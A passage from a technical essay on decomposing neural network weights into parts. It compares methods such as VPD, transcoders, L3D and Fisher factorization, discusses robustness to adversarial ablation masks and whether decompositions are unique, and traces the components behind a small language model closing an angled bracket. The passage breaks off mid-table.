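We can build such a list for the five-feature network. Suppose the data consist of five inputs, each with one feature at 1 and the rest at 0. Let u be an arrow of length 1 at right angles to w₁, so that none of the network's own five arrows points the same way. The invented component for feature i is

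θᵢ = u eᵢᵀ,

which reads feature i and writes u. With feature 1 on and only θ₁ in place, the value before the bias is 1 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere, so the output is 0.691 and four zeros. This is exactly what the real network returns. The other four inventions work in the same way, and a sixth component, W − (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄ + θ₅), makes the sum correct.

All five invented components write the same vector, whereas the real network uses five different vectors to keep its features apart. When features 1 and 2 are both on, which never happens in the data, the network returns 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, but θ₁ and θ₂ together return 1.691, 1.691, 0, 0, 0.

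Mechanistic faithfulness requires the output to survive the ablation of unimportant parts in any combination, which rules out this list without a new input. With feature 1 on, only θ₁ is marked as important. Removing all five other components does no harm, but removing only the sixth leaves the five invented components in place, and the output becomes 0.691 at every position. For example, θ₂ reads a feature that is off, but it still turns u into a 1 at position 2 when computing the output. The network's real second column produces only 0.309 there, which the bias cancels.

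For the cancelling pair R and −R, if we plot one component's mask against the other's, the possible values fill a square. The output is right only on the diagonal, where the masks are equal. Removing both components together tests only one corner, which lies on that diagonal, but mechanistic faithfulness requires the output to be right across the whole square.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of components accounts for a closing bracket in one sentence, and another set does so in a second sentence. If idle components are harmless in any combination, the two sets together will still give the right output on both sentences. A disposition covers many inputs, so researchers need to combine sets in this way to find its basis. They can't do this with the invented list, because adding θ₂ to θ₁ spoils the response to feature 1.

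### Choosing masks by gradient ascent

SPD's random masks measure the average damage from ablating unimportant pieces, but the worst-case damage can be far larger. Bushnaq and colleagues look for the worst case with a second optimiser that adjusts the masks to make the output as wrong as possible. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already taken.

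The masks still have the form m = g + (1 − g) r, where g is the causal importance, but r no longer has to be random. The optimiser calculates how the error would change with each r, moves every r slightly in the direction that increases the error, and clips any value outside the range 0 to 1. This is projected gradient ascent, whereas ordinary training uses gradient descent to reduce the error.

Suppose a decomposition wrongly marks R and −R as unimportant when feature 1 is on, and their masks start at 0.5 and 0.6. The first output is 0.863 instead of 0.691, an error that might pass a random test. Gradient ascent lowers the mask on R and raises the mask on −R until they reach 0 and 1. The output is now 3.309, 0, 0, 0, 0.809, and this larger error strongly pushes training to correct the decomposition. If the masks had started at 0.6 and 0.5, the same procedure would have settled on a much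 smaller error, so gradient ascent doesn't always find the worst case.

VPD trains the masks and subcomponents together, updating the masks three times for each subcomponent update. The masks carry over from one batch of text to the next, which saves computing time and makes them less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one text.

Another change concerns the sum of the parts. SPD only pushes its subcomponents towards adding up to the weights. VPD defines a remainder for each weight matrix W,

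Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ,

so that the subcomponents and the remainder always add up exactly. The remainder can have any rank, and a good deal of computation could hide in it. VPD therefore fixes its importance at 0, which means that the optimiser may ablate it at will, and also penalizes its size. The size penalty would not exclude the invented list, because its author could enter the leftover weights as an ordinary component. Only the ablation requirement does that.

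The full objective has five losses:

| Loss | What it penalizes | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output under masks chosen by gradient ascent | mechanistic faithfulness |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output under random masks | mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance | high importance values | few important pieces per input |
| Frequency | importance on many inputs | simple pieces |
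| Remainder size | weights missing from the subcomponents | parameter faithfulness |

The random masks remain because they prevent training from stalling early on and from improving the worst case at the expense of the average.

Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately leave out of training the obvious test of using the importance values themselves as masks. They found that a decomposition trained on this test easily achieves almost perfect reconstruction, without necessarily capturing any more of the language model's computation. The importance values are predicted by a single large transformer that sees the activations at every layer and every position in the text, including later positions. Going by its stated dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model. If its predictions were the only masks, it could learn whatever values happened to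 give the right output on each input. Under adversarial masks, it sets only the lower limits, and the optimiser chooses the values above them.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and has four layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a set of neurons with one matrix leading in and another leading out. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices in these layers, which hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. They left out the tables that turn tokens (words or fragments of words) into numbers and back.

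The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At any one position in a text, about 205 had an importance above zero, or 2.1 percent of those alive. That is eight or nine per matrix, though most of the matrices could have a rank as high as 768. The condition that a basis be idle on other inputs therefore looks much easier to meet with subcomponents than with whole matrices.

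How well these pieces reproduce the model depends on what happens to the rest. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The table gives this loss under each kind of mask, with the remainders removed, and the share of its training compute that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

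| What stays in the network | Loss | Training compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

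A loss of 2.94 means that the typical probability of the correct token is 5.3 percent instead of 6.7 percent. This drop is small, but models improve slowly late in training, and the original had already reached this loss after about an eighth of its training. What it learned afterwards may depend on pieces that the decomposition marks as unimportant, so the important pieces are a safer guide to the model's common, easily learned behaviors than to its finer ones. The only figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of to compare with that eighth is 10 percent, which other researchers obtained by replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse dictionary of 16 million entries. They warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

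The table also shows that the unimportant pieces still have some effect on the model, because its loss is lower when random masks leave part of each one in place than when only the important pieces are kept.

### Comparison with transcoders

Since a transcoder only imitates a layer, its units may fit the data without matching anything in the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders, whose units write to one layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several. With each method, they replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the cross-entropy loss rose. The loss rose less with VPD, whether they matched the methods by active units per matrix, active units per MLP or parameters in use.

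But VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, which is also what the comparison measures, while transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's clear lead disappeared. The best per-layer transcoder raised the loss by 0.18, and VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42.

The transcoders performed this well only under the conditions in which they had been trained. The figure of 0.18 comes from transcoders given clean activations, meaning those the original model would compute. When each transcoder instead received activations containing the errors of the transcoders before it, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 for those trained on clean activations. Transcoders trained with these errors present did poorly on clean activations, where the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. They had apparently learned to compensate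 for one another's errors, which the original MLPs do not do. VPD's result stayed about the same under every condition, which supports the claim that its pieces are less tailored to the test, although VPD gives up some accuracy.

A decomposition can also merely fit the data by splitting one mechanism into many narrow ones. Suppose a real mechanism needs two subcomponents. The decomposition could replace them with dozens, each matched to one kind of training text, and mark only one as important at a time. This would lower the importance loss, and the output would be right as long as all the others were off. But when the masks turn on several of them together, their combined output would be too large and point in the wrong direction.

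To test whether VPD avoids this in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at every size, this time counting those active at least once in a million tokens. The transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their units at every size. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about constant across the VPD runs, so the extra subcomponents were unnecessary.

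They also counted how many units in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, which would suggest that the larger one had split them. The share was 57 percent for per-layer transcoders and 2.7 percent for VPD. This result is weaker evidence than the flat count, because VPD runs generally resemble one another little, and a unit with no match in the other run can't have two.

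### How much robustness is enough

The main weakness appears when the optimiser that chooses the masks has more time. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between 20 and 320 steps and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output,

D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the probability that the original model gives to a token, q is the probability after ablation, and the sum runs over all tokens. A divergence of 0 means that the outputs are identical.

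| Steps of gradient ascent | Divergence from the original output |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the tokens that the original model favours lose on average a little more than half of their probability, and the model can still write text that is not complete nonsense. The later figures are much larger. A model that gave each of its 50,277 tokens the same probability could not diverge from the original by more than 10.8. Ablating only "unimportant" pieces can therefore leave the model much worse than one that picks tokens uniformly at random.

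Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused circuits still add a little noise to the computation. Suppose that 10,000 unused pieces each change a token's score by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that together they cancel. Random masks shift the score by about 0.03, which has little effect. But masks that keep every upward piece and remove every downward one shift it by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by almost 150. So even a correct decomposition into the network's real circuits would fail a test of complete robustness.

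For this reason they want the masks to expose systematic faults, which affect many inputs, rather than exploit the noise in a single one. For example, an engineer might want to erase a model's knowledge of biology by ablating the components that matter only in biological texts. The rest of the model's behavior should stay the same, and the engineer's masks are very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input. They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the ablations people will want to perform.

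The argument shows convincingly that the target should not be zero, but it does not explain a divergence of 40. In the test that produced this figure, the optimiser already had to use the same r for each subcomponent across all 128 texts in the batch. The researchers imposed this restriction to stop it from exploiting noise in single texts, so the damage looks at least partly systematic. However, the optimiser could adjust some 39,000 values, which may be enough to fit the noise in 128 texts together. One could settle this by finding the masks on one batch and applying them to another. If the damage carried over, noise in the first batch could not explain it.

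How robust components need to be also depends on how people choose what to ablate. An engineer who removes a list of components related to biology has no reason to hit on a harmful combination. But researchers looking for the smallest set of components behind a behavior often use an optimiser, which may select a set that gives the right output only because of how the remaining components happen to be masked. Robustness to random ablation is not enough for this kind of search.

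One could also object that a causal basis doesn't need to be this robust. Someone who could rearrange the rest of a glass atom by atom could probably stop it from breaking without touching the bonds that make it fragile. Similarly, a component that fails under some elaborate change to the rest of the network could still be part of the basis. But the ablation test is also meant to show that the component belongs to the network at all, and excusing failures weakens that evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues list the lack of robustness as a limitation and suspect that substantially higher levels are achievable. For now, their results support claims about what particular components do under ordinary ablations better than claims that a set of components is complete.

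### Other decompositions of language models

Before VPD, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They noticed that SPD's small importance networks process one position at a time. If a sentence contains the word "bank" twice, the networks may have to give both occurrences the same importance, even if only one affects the next word. Christensen and Smith added a small attention network so that importance could depend on the surrounding text.

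They first tested this on a toy transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Its task was to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and repeat the token that followed it. The known solution is an induction head, in which the first layer marks each token with information about the one before it, and the second uses this mark to find the right token and copy it. SPD recovered both steps. Five of the six matrices it decomposed needed one subcomponent each, and the sixth, which carries the copied token's identity, needed 11.

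The outputs matched almost perfectly, but the attention pattern in the first layer diverged by 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. This may be harmless, since only a few positions affect the answer, but checking only the final output would have missed it. Christensen and Smith trained with random masks and also with the importance values as masks, the test that Bushnaq and colleagues later left out.

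They then decomposed GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters, using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the corresponding directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport but had little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. So it seems to use at least partly different weights to go from athlete to sport than from sport to athlete.

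With only two sentences, the method could easily invent one component for each. Christensen and Smith recognized that unused subcomponents could take on computations that the original model does not perform, so they also trained with only some of the layers decomposed at a time. They then checked the edits on 100 further examples. Both precautions are useful, but Christensen and Smith did not test the decomposition with adversarial masks.

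Two methods from 2026 reach larger models by changing what counts as a decomposition. Sparse weight decomposition, which appeared in August, writes each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, with the coordinates between them as the parts. It was tested on models up to Qwen3.5-27B. When it replaced one matrix at a time, it matched the accuracy of transcoders on new text with less than 1 percent of their training data. Replacing all the matrices at once required further training of the nonzero values, after which the products may no longer equal the original weights.

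Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, regard the parts found in this way as hard to interpret. In September they proposed a method that ties each part to a feature in the model's activations. One sparse list of numbers has to reconstruct the activations, as in sparse dictionary learning, and also switches the weight components on and off. If component c reads along v_c and writes along u_c, the method approximates the matrix's output on an activation x as

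ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c,

where g_c is 1 when feature c is present and 0 otherwise. Training compares ŷ directly with the matrix's real output, without running the rest of the model. This makes the method practical for larger models, but it drops both the requirement that the components add up to the weights and the ablation losses.

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models, with an average of 32 components active per token. To measure how easy the components are to interpret, they gave another language model four texts on which a component is active and one from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

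| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation-grounded decomposition | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD trained on the matrix's output as well | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD did no better than chance on Gemma (about 2 billion parameters) and barely better on Qwen (about 8 billion). Bushnaq and colleagues had found its subcomponents about as interpretable as transcoder units in a smaller model. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the weight on the importance loss as one of the most sensitive settings, but Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three of their models. Cao and colleagues also gave VPD 36,864 subcomponents for a single matrix of Gemma or Qwen, nearly as many as Bushnaq and colleagues used for a whole network. However, VPD still scored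 near chance on the larger models when Cao and colleagues ignored weakly important subcomponents, and adjusting the sparsity automatically did not change their conclusions. At the least, VPD does not yet work on models of this size without considerable effort.

The new method also did better than VPD on edits. Cao and colleagues picked a feature in the activations, found the components that most affected it, and subtracted them from the weights. They then measured how well the effect was confined to that feature. In Qwen-3-8B, the edits were 6.7 times as well confined as edits to randomly chosen components, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and traced a known circuit that completes a sentence with whichever of two names has not been repeated. Subtracting one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed an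 attention pattern that this circuit depends on.

These are good results for interpretation and editing, but they do not show that the components are parts of the weights. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a special case of their method, and a transcoder is a substitute for the layer it imitates. Subtracting a matrix from the weights changes the network whether or not the network contained that matrix. For example, subtracting R from W changes the response to feature 1, although R was never part of the network. The comparison with randomly chosen components doesn't remove this doubt, because those components come from the same list. It shows that the method can identify which of its components affect a given feature, but not whether the matrix is made of such components.

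## Grouping the pieces and asking whether the grouping is unique

VPD found about ten thousand pieces in the small language model. Each piece has rank one and belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism may not fit into one piece. Some functions span several layers, and an operation that passes on ten independent numbers needs a matrix of rank ten. Identifying the weights that underlie such a behavior requires deciding which pieces belong together.

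Nobody knew the right groups for the language model in advance, so Bushnaq and colleagues wrote an explicit procedure for grouping pieces into components. They rarely used it because most of the pieces were easy enough to interpret on their own. But a piece that is easy to interpret can still be a fragment of a component, and understanding the fragment doesn't by itself explain what the whole component does.

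### Many splits of one matrix

The identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, shows why single pieces can mislead. Here are two ways of writing the 2×2 identity as a sum of two rank-one matrices:

```
1 0     1 0     0 0
0 1  =  0 0  +  0 1

1 0     ½ ½      ½ −½
0 1  =  ½ ½  +  −½  ½
```

The first pair passes on the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately, and the second passes on the amounts along the two diagonals. Any other two directions at right angles would also work, and so would many pairs that are not at right angles, because parameter faithfulness fixes only the sum of the pieces.

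We can sometimes use minimality to choose between the splits. If every input produced a vector along one of the axes, the first split would need one piece per input and the second would need two. But suppose we insert the identity matrix into the middle of the five-feature network, where the input has been reduced to two numbers. Five arrows, one for each feature, now pass through it. A piece is idle for a feature only if the direction it reads is at right angles to that feature's arrow, which can be true for at most one of the five. In the best split, therefore, each piece is idle for a different feature, and the other three features need both pieces. We can choose the two features in ten ways, and nothing in the network makes one choice better than the others.

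Using more pieces would not help. The identity is also the sum of five pieces, 0.4 × wᵢwᵢᵀ, one for each feature's arrow, but every feature needs all five. If we turn on feature 1 and keep only its own piece, the first output is 0.091 instead of 0.691, because the other four pieces contribute the rest.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran this experiment with SPD on both sizes of the toy network, where APD failed. In the smaller network, SPD again found the five columns of W and two pieces for the identity matrix. In the larger one, it found 40 columns and ten pieces for the identity matrix. So the number of pieces reflects the network, but the direction of each piece in the identity matrix depends partly on chance in the run. Grouping the smaller network's two pieces into one rank-two component removes this dependence, because the pieces add up to the same matrix however it is split.

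### Grouping by description length

Like APD, the grouping procedure for VPD starts from the minimum description length principle. It counts a group as important wherever any of its pieces has an importance above 0.01. If there are k groups, the cost of a grouping is

cost = Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of positions in the text at which group i is important, and rᵢ is its total rank across all matrices.

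The first term measures the bits needed to tell a reader who already has the full list of groups which ones mattered at each position, at log₂ k bits per group. The second term measures the length of an explanation for a reader who wants to understand a single position and needs the weights of each important group written out, which takes longer for groups of higher rank. The parameter α sets how much the second term counts.

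Suppose that two pieces are important equally often, and that when one is important the other is too in a fraction c of cases. With many groups, merging them lowers the cost if

α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k) / 2.

With 10,000 groups and α = 1, two pieces belong in the same group if they coincide more than 13 percent of the time. With α = 10, they have to coincide more than 60 percent of the time. Two pieces that always coincide belong in the same group at any value of α.

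The procedure starts with every piece in its own group and merges two groups at a time until one remains. It then goes back to the grouping where merging stopped lowering the cost. Always taking the best merge could lead to a poor grouping later, so the procedure chooses partly at random. It has about an 18 percent chance of picking the best pair and a 63 percent chance of picking one of the best five.

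In the five-feature network with the inserted identity, the rule would merge the identity's two pieces only if α is below about 5.3, assuming that the features appear one at a time and equally often. With a higher α, one of the ten arbitrary splits would remain and look like two separate mechanisms. The network does not determine α, so we have to choose it based on what we want from a description. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they did not tune it carefully, so their components may not be the best grouping available.

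The procedure also groups pieces only when they are important at the same position in a text. In an induction head, for example, some pieces work at the earlier occurrence of a token and others at the later one. If these pieces are never important at the same position, the procedure won't group them. This is a serious gap when looking for the weights that underlie a behavior, because many language model behaviors carry information from one word to another, such as closing a bracket opened several words earlier.

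Another difficulty is that grouping comes after splitting. During training, VPD may mask two pieces independently even if they will later be grouped into one component with a single mask. This makes the ablation test too strict, and VPD's description may be longer than necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much this matters in practice. They also point out that a short list of weights is only a proxy for a simple computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

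### A dispute over one matrix

In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD and SPD split the matrix leading out of the neurons differently. APD found about 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 pieces, many of which were important even when only one input was on. Bushnaq and colleagues, some of whom had also developed APD, concluded that the 50 pieces form a single part of rank 50, which is the whole matrix.

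They blame APD's answer on a poor choice of k, the number of components allowed per input. They also cite SPD's cleaner results on this network and a then-unpublished mathematical theory of theirs that fits SPD's answer. The cleaner results are more a reason to trust SPD in general than evidence about this matrix. More direct evidence is that SPD also splits the matrix into about one piece per function when the penalty on importance is too high, and that setting makes the reconstruction less accurate.

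There is also a geometric reason to treat the output matrix as a single part. Each input produces its own pattern of activity in the 50 neurons. A part that served only input 42 would have to map the patterns of the other 99 inputs to zero, because no later step could hide its effect. If those 99 patterns span all 50 dimensions, as they presumably do, only the zero matrix does this, so parts that each serve one function can only approximate the output matrix. The matrix leading into the neurons doesn't have this problem, because its 100 inputs arrive along independent directions.

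Even when nobody knows a network's parts, researchers could test such a disagreement by finding an ablation for which the two answers predict different results. If input 7 had its own output part, halving that part would leave the response to input 42 unchanged. If the whole matrix is one part, the response to input 42 should shift. But the result would be a matter of degree, and APD's parts had already roughly passed a similar test, with outputs that kept nearly their usual shape. An experiment can measure the error that comes with the finer description, and researchers would still have to decide how much error is acceptable.

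If the output matrix is correctly treated as a single part, the weights underlying the response to input 42 are that input's own piece of the input matrix and the output matrix, which 99 other responses also use.

### Whether repeated runs agree

Another check is to run a method again from a different random starting point and see whether it finds the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model five times. For each part found in one run, they looked for the most similar part in another, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs, so 1 would mean perfect agreement.

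| Parts compared | Average best match |
| --- | --- |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD, grouped components | 0.32 |
| VPD, whole pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
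| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |

The whole pieces match far better than chance, but a cosine of 0.28 means an angle of about 74°, which is not close. The cosine is low partly because, for two rank-one matrices, it is the product of the cosine between their reading directions and the cosine between their writing directions, so it is lower than either. Arbitrary splits could also lower it. If one run split the identity matrix along the axes and another along the diagonals, their pieces would have a cosine of only 0.5, although both splits would be correct.

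Grouping should correct for arbitrary splits, because the two halves of the identity matrix add up to the same matrix in both runs, so once grouped they would match with a score of 1. Yet grouping raised VPD's score only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either the procedure failed to find the right groups, which is plausible given its limits, or the runs differ in more than how they divide the same components.

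Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these figures matter. Networks may be easy to train because many different settings of the weights work equally well, and the researchers suspect that there may likewise be many equally good decompositions. They would rather have a faithful decomposition than a repeatable one, which is reasonable, since a list of the network's neurons would be the same every time but no more useful for that reason. Still, if two runs produce different weights as the basis of the same behavior, we need to explain how both results could be right.

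### Parts defined by sensitivity

Some methods define parts by how sensitive the output is to a change in the weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, split gradients instead of weights. For each input, they measure the difference between the network's output and its output on another, randomly chosen input, then compute the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. Their method, L3D, looks for directions in parameter space such that, for any input, a weighted sum of a few of them reproduces this gradient.

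In the five-feature network with only feature 1 on, a small change to the weights affects the output only if it alters column 1, and the gradient points along w₁. This is the direction of Z₁, the piece we found by hand. L3D likewise found five directions nearly parallel to the columns in its own five-feature network, though its reconstructed gradients had an error of 19 percent.

But the gradient gives only a direction, so Z₁, −Z₁ and 3Z₁ all count as the same part, and the parts do not have to add up to the weights. A network can also be sensitive to a weight that currently does nothing. If the output is w × x, with w = 0 and x = 1, the gradient with respect to w is 1, although w contributes nothing to the output. Similarly, a crack would make a sound glass break more easily, but a crack that isn't there is not part of why the glass is fragile. L3D finds places where a change would affect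 a response, which is useful for editing a network, but those places may not be part of the response's causal basis, which has to exist already.

Another toy test shows how grouping can depend on the data. Chrisman and colleagues trained a network on 30 inputs in six sets of five, where the inputs in a set always switched on or off together. L3D found six parts, one per set. They wanted this result, but it doesn't show whether the weights are organised in six blocks or only the inputs are. VPD's grouping procedure has the same weakness, because it merges pieces that are active together in the text, whatever the reason. Chrisman and colleagues also ask whether a decomposition should include a circuit that serves as scaffolding for every output. The disputed output matrix would be one such circuit, and a method that looks for parts relevant to only some inputs could easily miss it or split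 it.

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, measure sensitivity across all of a model's predictions at once. For each input x they compute a Fisher matrix F(x), a table with a row and a column for every weight. If we change the weights by a small vector δ, the divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

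½ δᵀF(x)δ.

The method then approximates each input's Fisher matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices hⱼhⱼᵀ, which are shared across inputs, with non-negative coefficients. Each hⱼ is a direction in parameter space that matters more for some inputs than for others. The full Fisher matrices would be too large to work with, so the method uses compressed versions and reconstructs the directions afterwards.

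In a language model with 360 million parameters, one component responded most strongly to questions about losing weight quickly and another to questions about the year someone died. Human judges found a common theme in 78 percent of the components on one task and 90 percent on another, compared with 3 percent and 1 percent of random groups of inputs. Changing the weights along a component's direction altered predictions 12 to 45 times as much on its top examples as on random examples, depending on the task.

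These components were substantially similar across different random starting points, although less so when there were more of them. But when Matena and Raffel asked for more components, general ones tended to split into several specific ones. In VPD, by contrast, the number of live pieces is stable, but the pieces themselves vary from run to run. If either method had found the network's one set of parts, we would expect both the number and the parts to be stable. Matena and Raffel warn against reading a component as proof that the model runs a particular algorithm.

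### Counting the explanations that fit

In a very small network, researchers can try every candidate explanation and count how many pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Researchers removed every possible selection of neurons and connections from a network and found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork. They also started from an algorithm made of logic gates and searched for neurons that tracked its steps even when the researchers altered them. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

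Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this comparison had only one. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest explanation did not reliably leave a single explanation.

Many of these alternatives matter less for a causal basis than for a full explanation. The 536 interpretations of a subnetwork differ on what its neurons compute, but they all concern the same weights. We could similarly identify the bonds that make a glass fragile while disagreeing about how to describe them. The 85 subnetworks are a more direct challenge because they are different sets of weights that each suffice. But a subnetwork that computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed need not be what produces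 the answer in the full network. Prior and her co-authors require a basis to be operative as well as sufficient, and this test shows only that each subnetwork would be sufficient alone.

The test is also weaker than mechanistic faithfulness, because it removes everything outside the subnetwork at once. Some of the 85 might fail if only part of the rest were removed. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. It is an open question whether VPD's criteria would leave only one answer. A network this small would be a good one to test this on, by decomposing it many times and counting the distinct results that hold up under every ablation.

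### Real parts or useful ones

Realists about mechanisms hold that a trained network has a definite set of parts, so when two decompositions disagree, at least one is wrong. The toy networks support this view, since APD, SPD and L3D all find the same five columns. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge assuming that real networks have such mechanisms too, but the poor match between VPD's runs does little to support that assumption. A realist can correctly reply that the methods are young and the settings poorly tuned.

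The pragmatic view is that a decomposition is good if it helps us predict and control the network, and there may be several good ones. Méloux and colleagues present this as one reasonable response to their results. They compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues take a similar view when they leave out the slight influence of unused circuits, which makes the description much shorter and rarely affects its predictions. The drawback is that two researchers with different purposes could correctly name different weights as the basis of the same behavior.

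One can hold that the basis is real and still divide it in whichever way is most useful. Prior and her co-authors' definition allows a basis to be a complex of properties and does not require a single way of listing them. The two splits of the identity matrix are different lists of the same thing. Researchers could therefore compare decompositions by adding up the weights that each run marks as important for closing brackets and checking whether the sums agree. Matching pieces or groups one at a time, as in the table above, could miss such an agreement.

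If the sums are close, the differences between the pieces matter little for finding the basis. If the sums are far apart, either one of the runs has the wrong weights or the network contains more than one set of weights that is enough to produce the behavior, like the two halves of Schaffer's rock.

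## Picking out and testing the components behind one behavior

Before researchers can compare the weights behind bracket closing across two runs, they need a way to find those weights in a single run. The importance values are too broad for this. The subcomponents they select at each position together reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not only a closing bracket. Even a short, simple prompt tends to use hundreds of subcomponents.

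Bushnaq and colleagues narrow the components down to those needed for one prediction. They then trace how these components influence one another and ablate some of them to see whether the prediction gets worse. For one behavior, they also edit the weights.

### Pruning to a single prediction

The procedure starts with one prompt, one position in it and one token that the model might predict there. The researchers freeze the subcomponents and train new importance values for this prediction alone. A subcomponent can stay only if the original importance network already gave it a value above zero on the prompt. The loss is

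−½ ln p_random − ½ ln p_adversarial + λ × importance penalty,

where p_random is the probability of the chosen token under random masks and p_adversarial is its probability under masks chosen by gradient ascent. The subcomponents whose new importance stays above zero form the pruned set.

The set depends on several choices. A larger λ tends to give a smaller set, and Bushnaq and colleagues used values between 0.05 and 0.1 for different predictions, so small differences in size mean little. Their adversary is also weak, because it takes only four steps of gradient ascent and adjusts only the pieces that were important on the prompt to begin with, while the others get random masks. This restriction keeps it from exploiting noise in thousands of inactive pieces, which is a greater risk with a single prompt, but a stronger adversary would probably have made the set larger.

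The choice of pruning target also affects which components are kept. Since −ln p keeps falling as the chosen token's probability p rises, pruning can discard components that lower p, and the remaining ones may then give the token a much higher probability than the full model does. Yet a causal basis should account for the probability the model actually gives a response, including whatever lowers it. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative loss that compares all the token probabilities at that position with the original model's. This would keep the components that lower p, but also components that affect only other tokens.

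Researchers can also prune without random or adversarial masks. They multiply each subcomponent by its importance, which removes everything outside the selected set, and require only that the model still make the right prediction. This leaves far fewer subcomponents than pruning with those masks. A lot of earlier work on finding subnetworks used a similar method.

### An angled bracket

On the prompt "< u , v", the 67-million-parameter model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Pruning with adversarial masks leaves 158 subcomponents. This total appears to include a subcomponent once for each position where the prediction requires it, so there are somewhat fewer distinct subcomponents.

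To trace influence, the researchers calculate attributions between pairs of pieces. The activation a_c of a subcomponent c is the amount of its reading direction in the numbers that reach it. The attribution from an earlier piece b to c is

(∂a_c/∂a_b)* × a_b × g_b,

where g_b is the importance of b. The derivative is the rate at which a_c changes with a_b, and the star means that the calculation holds all other subcomponents fixed, so that only the direct influence counts. Drawing the pieces as points and the attributions as arrows gives an attribution graph.

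An attention layer compares a query from the current position with keys at earlier positions, and brings forward information, called values, from positions that match well. Judging by the attributions and the texts on which each piece is active, the model closes the bracket roughly as follows. At "v", layer 1 attention brings forward information about "<", partly because some of its pieces routinely attend to recent tokens and partly because others respond to formatting boundaries. This information helps form a layer 2 query that matches opening delimiters, and layer 2 attention then brings forward details about which kind of bracket is open. MLP pieces in layers 2 and 3 use these details to raise the score of ">".

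Bushnaq and colleagues checked parts of this account by removing pieces from the full model.

| Pieces removed | Probability of ">" | What the model predicts instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.547 | |
| One late MLP piece | 0.158 | Other delimiters |
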